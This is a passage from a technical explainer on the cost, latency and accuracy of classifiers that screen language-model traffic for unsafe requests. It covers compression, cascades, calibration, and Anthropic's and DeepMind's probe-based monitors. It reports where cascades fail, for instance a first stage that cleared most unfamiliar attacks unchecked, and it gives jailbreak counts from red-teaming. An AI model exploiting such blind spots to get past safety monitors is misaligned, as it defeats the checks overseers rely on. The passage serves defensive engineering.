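| 95th-percentile latency, one request at a time | 67 ms | 165 ms |
| Cost per million requests, full load | $15.54 | $46.93 |

Prem assumes an H200 graphics card that costs $7.91 an hour and handles as many simultaneous requests as it can while 95% of them finish within 500 ms. To match Prem's costs per million requests, the card must handle about 141 requests a second with MiniGuard and 47 with the 8B model. If it handled requests one at a time at the latencies in the table, a million requests would cost about $147 with MiniGuard and $363 with the 8B model. Batching requests therefore saves more money than using the smaller model.

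The small model's speed advantage also depends on the hardware. Prem reports that MiniGuard is 2 to 2.5 times as fast as the 8B model with one to eight simultaneous requests, and 4 to 5 times as fast on the L40S, an older and cheaper card. MiniGuard runs at 8-bit precision, so if the 8B model ran at 16-bit, compressing it would narrow the gap. MiniGuard is faster, but its macro F1 in production is about 9% lower.

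Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares classifiers from NVIDIA, Meta, Google, IBM, OpenAI and others on the same 7,232 prompts. It measures latency on 450 of those prompts, run one at a time on B200-class GPUs. Artificial Analysis produced the benchmark in partnership with NVIDIA, whose classifiers are among those compared, but says it conducted the analysis independently.

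The benchmark is useful for shortlisting larger classifiers but less useful for choosing a small one, because the sizes it lists range from 4 to 120 billion parameters. It doesn't measure throughput under load, which determines cost, and it timed OpenAI's moderation service over the internet while the other models ran locally. A team should repeat the latency test on its own hardware, with its own input lengths and traffic from its busiest hour.

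### Training a large model and compressing it

A team can also fine-tune a large model and then shrink it. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, so a 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. Pruning removes weights or whole layers that contribute little.

Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model and compressed it with GPTQ, which rounds the weights layer by layer and adjusts those not yet rounded to offset the errors. They report that the compressed model keeps over 98% of its benchmark accuracy, with 3.7 times lower latency and 4.2 times less memory. Its 95th-percentile latency is 274.6 ms.

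Quantisation removes no parameters, so the model that Wang and Li describe as 3.3B still has 14 billion. Those parameters need 28 GB at 16 bits and 6.7 GB after a 4.2-fold reduction, which is about what a 3.3B model needs at 16 bits. The compressed model performs about 23 times as many operations per input token as a 0.6B model. Compression therefore helps most when memory is the limit or when the model generates many tokens, and less when a busy server mainly reads long inputs.

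They start with a large model because they believe accuracy increases with size. They report that models of up to 4B struggle with ambiguous wording and reworded attacks, while models above 10B do better. However, they show no experiment that trains several sizes on the same data, and the results in their tables barely support the claim. On English prompts, Qwen3Guard's average F1 rises only from 82.4% at 0.6B to 83.9% at 8B, and ShieldGemma scores 72.0% at 9B and 72.1% at 27B.

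Keeping "over 98%" of accuracy could also mean losing more than it seems. The compressed model averages 87.1% on those prompts, so a 2% relative loss would be about 1.8 points, which is more than Qwen3Guard gains from a 13-fold increase in size. Some of the damage can also fail to show up in benchmarks, as happened when Prem converted MiniGuard to 8-bit precision.

In 2024, Meta compressed an already small model to make Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, which was meant to run on a phone. Majhi and colleagues cite it as evidence that a quantised and pruned Llama Guard can run in real time on mobile processors. At 4 bits each, a billion weights need about 0.5 GB, so such a classifier can check messages without sending them to a server. OpenGuardrails' compressed model needs 13 times as much memory and is meant for servers.

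To choose between compression and a smaller model, a team can compare two classifiers that use the same memory, such as an 8B model at 4 bits and a 2B model at 16 bits. The team should train both on the same data. After compressing the larger model, it should set a new threshold for each classifier to match the product's false-positive rate, then compare their recall.

### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap classifier on everything and a costlier one only where the first is suspicious or unsure. If the first stage costs c₁ per request, the second costs c₂, and the first stage passes on a share e of requests, the expected cost is

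c₁ + e × c₂

With MiniGuard's prices and e = 10%, a million requests cost $15.54 + 0.1 × $46.93 = $20.23, or 57% less than running the 8B model on everything. The cascade is cheaper than the 8B model alone if the first stage passes on less than 67% of requests.

The saving has a price in missed attacks. Suppose 10,000 of those million requests are unsafe, the first stage passes on 90% of them, and the second stage catches 95% of what it receives:

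| | Unsafe requests |
|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 |
| Cleared by the first stage | 1,000 |
| Passed on but missed by the second stage | 450 |
| Caught | 8,550 |

The cascade's recall is 85.5%, compared with 95% if the large model had checked everything with the same accuracy. Even a perfect second stage couldn't raise it above 90%. The first stage therefore needs very high recall, but many false positives are acceptable there because the second stage will clear most of them.

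If the stages run one after the other, a request that goes through both takes roughly 67 + 165 = 232 ms in this example. When the first stage sends more than 5% of requests to the second, the slowest 5% will normally all have gone through both. Compared with using the large model alone, average latency falls, but 95th-percentile latency rises.

### Why a cascade depends on calibration

The first stage uses its own score to decide which requests to pass on, so the cascade works only if that score reliably reflects the risk. Suppose the first stage clears every request that scores below 5%. If it gives a score of 2% to a group of requests of which 20% are unsafe, it clears one unsafe request for every four harmless ones. If it gives 10% to everyday requests, it sends most of the traffic to the expensive model.

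UniGuard shows how much calibration can affect cost. Its 0.6B model handles about three-quarters of cases itself with the calibration term and two-fifths without it. At MiniGuard's prices, passing 25% of requests to the 8B model costs $27.27 per million requests, and passing on 60% costs $43.70, only 7% less than using the 8B model for every request.

In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested calibrated routing between Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They used held-out examples to estimate how much more accurate the large model would be at each level of the small model's confidence, then used the large model where they expected the largest gain. This beat the same method with uncalibrated confidence on five tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding.

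The benefit shrank on unfamiliar inputs. In a separate test with image classifiers, Hao and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the small and large models the cascade closed, averaged over all budgets. Random routing would score 0.5. The cascade scored 0.80 on ordinary images but only 0.54 on images with heavy artificial fog.

A cascade of safety classifiers can miss new kinds of attack if an early stage confidently labels them safe. Majhi and colleagues built a cascade called GuardChain, with a keyword filter, a classifier that works from word frequencies, and a 130-million-parameter neural model called Mamba. The second stage passes an input to Mamba only if its score is within 0.15 of the 0.5 threshold. It confidently labelled as safe 72% of attacks from sources missing from its training data, so Mamba never checked them. The cascade's F1 was 0.573, compared with 0.981 for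 Mamba alone.

Mamba's score is less impressive than it looks, because 97% of the prompts in that test are malicious and the published figures imply that Mamba flagged about 42 of the 100 safe ones. Still, the cascade missed most of the attacks that Mamba would have caught. It also saved less money than reported. Majhi and colleagues give its cost as $3.58 per million requests, compared with $6.80 for Mamba alone, but this leaves out the cost of running the second stage on the 20% of prompts that reached it. Including that raises the cascade's cost to about $4.15.

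Temperature scaling can't fix this kind of failure, and changing the threshold may not either. If new attacks score lower than harmless requests, a threshold low enough to catch them would send nearly everything to the second stage. The first stage needs training examples of those attacks, or a model that recognises more than familiar words. A team can notice the problem early by sending a random 1% of cleared requests to the second stage. In the example with MiniGuard's prices, that would add about 42 cents per million.

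### Constitutional Classifiers++

The best-documented cascade on real traffic comes from Anthropic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe classifiers that stop people from using Claude to obtain help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They tested four designs. The compute figures are relative to the oldest:

| Design | Compute | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Production requests refused |
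|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

In the third design, the first stage costs about a third as much as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. By the cost formula, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the cost of running the second stage on all traffic, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that total, as Cunningham and colleagues report. The design used 5.4 times less compute than the single classifier, but a newer and better-optimised second stage explains a threefold reduction by itself.

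Most of the remaining cost was in the first stage, so a smaller second stage would have saved little. The fourth design replaces the first stage with a linear probe, which reads signals that Claude already computes while it answers. A probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. Almost all of the cascade's cost is then e × c₂. In production the probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the formula gives 0.055. This is about an eighth of 0.43, which matches the reported saving.

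The second stage averages the probe's raw score with that of a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The two make different mistakes, so together they catch more attacks than either alone. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system would add about 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first version of these classifiers.

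The evidence supports the savings well, but it doesn't establish that the system is more robust than the single classifier, because one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts and two in 226,000 are too few to show a difference. It does show that the cheaper system has no obvious new weakness, probably because the team set the first stage of the earlier cascade to pass nearly all known attacks to the next stage. A probe requires access to the main model's internal signals, which a company that rents its model through an API usually lacks.

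Google DeepMind found a similar saving when it combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). The system uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low, and leaves the other requests to Flash. Sending Flash 8% of requests gave a lower error rate than using the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. The researchers also report that the combination beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, which would mean sending Flash only about 2% of requests of average length. OpenAI also uses smaller classifiers to select what its Safety Reasoner checks, according to *Exstill* (2026).

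A cascade adds a second model to maintain and monitor. Uber tested one that combined text similarity with a language model and rejected it partly for that reason. For a small team, one well-trained classifier may be the better choice even if it costs slightly more per request.

### A full budget

Suppose a team can either improve the training data for a 0.6B classifier or switch to an 8B one. It expects both to meet its targets for recall and false positives. These are assumed prices for the data work:

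| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | 5,000 requests, 3 annotators, $0.50 per label | $7,500 |
| Expert review | 1,000 disputed labels at $3 | $3,000 |
| Generated examples | 100 million tokens at $5 per million | $500 |
| Training runs | 125 hours at $8 | $1,000 |
| Engineer | 4 weeks at $4,000 | $16,000 |
| Total | | $28,000 |

The team needs a human-labelled test set whichever option it chooses, so the table leaves that out. Using Prem's prices, the larger model costs $46.93 − $15.54 = $31.39 more per million requests. The data work pays for itself within M months if monthly traffic, in millions of requests, exceeds

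one-time cost / (extra cost per million × M)

Over 12 months, the two options cost the same at 28,000 / (31.39 × 12), or about 74 million requests a month. Below that volume, the larger model is cheaper, provided the team pays only for the computing time it uses and the cards are always full.

Cards rarely run at full capacity, because a team needs enough of them for its busiest hour. If average load is 20% of capacity, each request costs five times as much as at full load on either model, and break-even falls to about 15 million requests a month.

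A team that rents whole cards pays more only when it needs another card. At 20% average load, one H200 can serve about 25 million requests a month with the 8B model and 74 million with the 0.6B one. Below 25 million, either model needs one card, so the smaller one saves money only if it can run on cheaper hardware. Just above 25 million, the 8B model needs a second card at about $5,800 a month, and the savings from using the 0.6B model instead cover the cost of the data work in five months.

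The size of the data project matters just as much. If a smaller project, like MiniGuard's set of targeted examples, cost $5,000, the break-even point with full cards would fall from 74 million to 13 million requests a month. Regular relabelling as policies change would raise it again.

Small differences in accuracy can outweigh these savings. If the 0.6B classifier's false-positive rate is 0.1 percentage points higher, it wrongly flags about 1,000 more requests per million. If each false flag costs the business more than about three cents in support time or lost customers, the extra flags cost more than the $31.39 saved. Missed attacks can cost far more, so the team should add the expected cost of both kinds of error to each option's serving bill before comparing the options.
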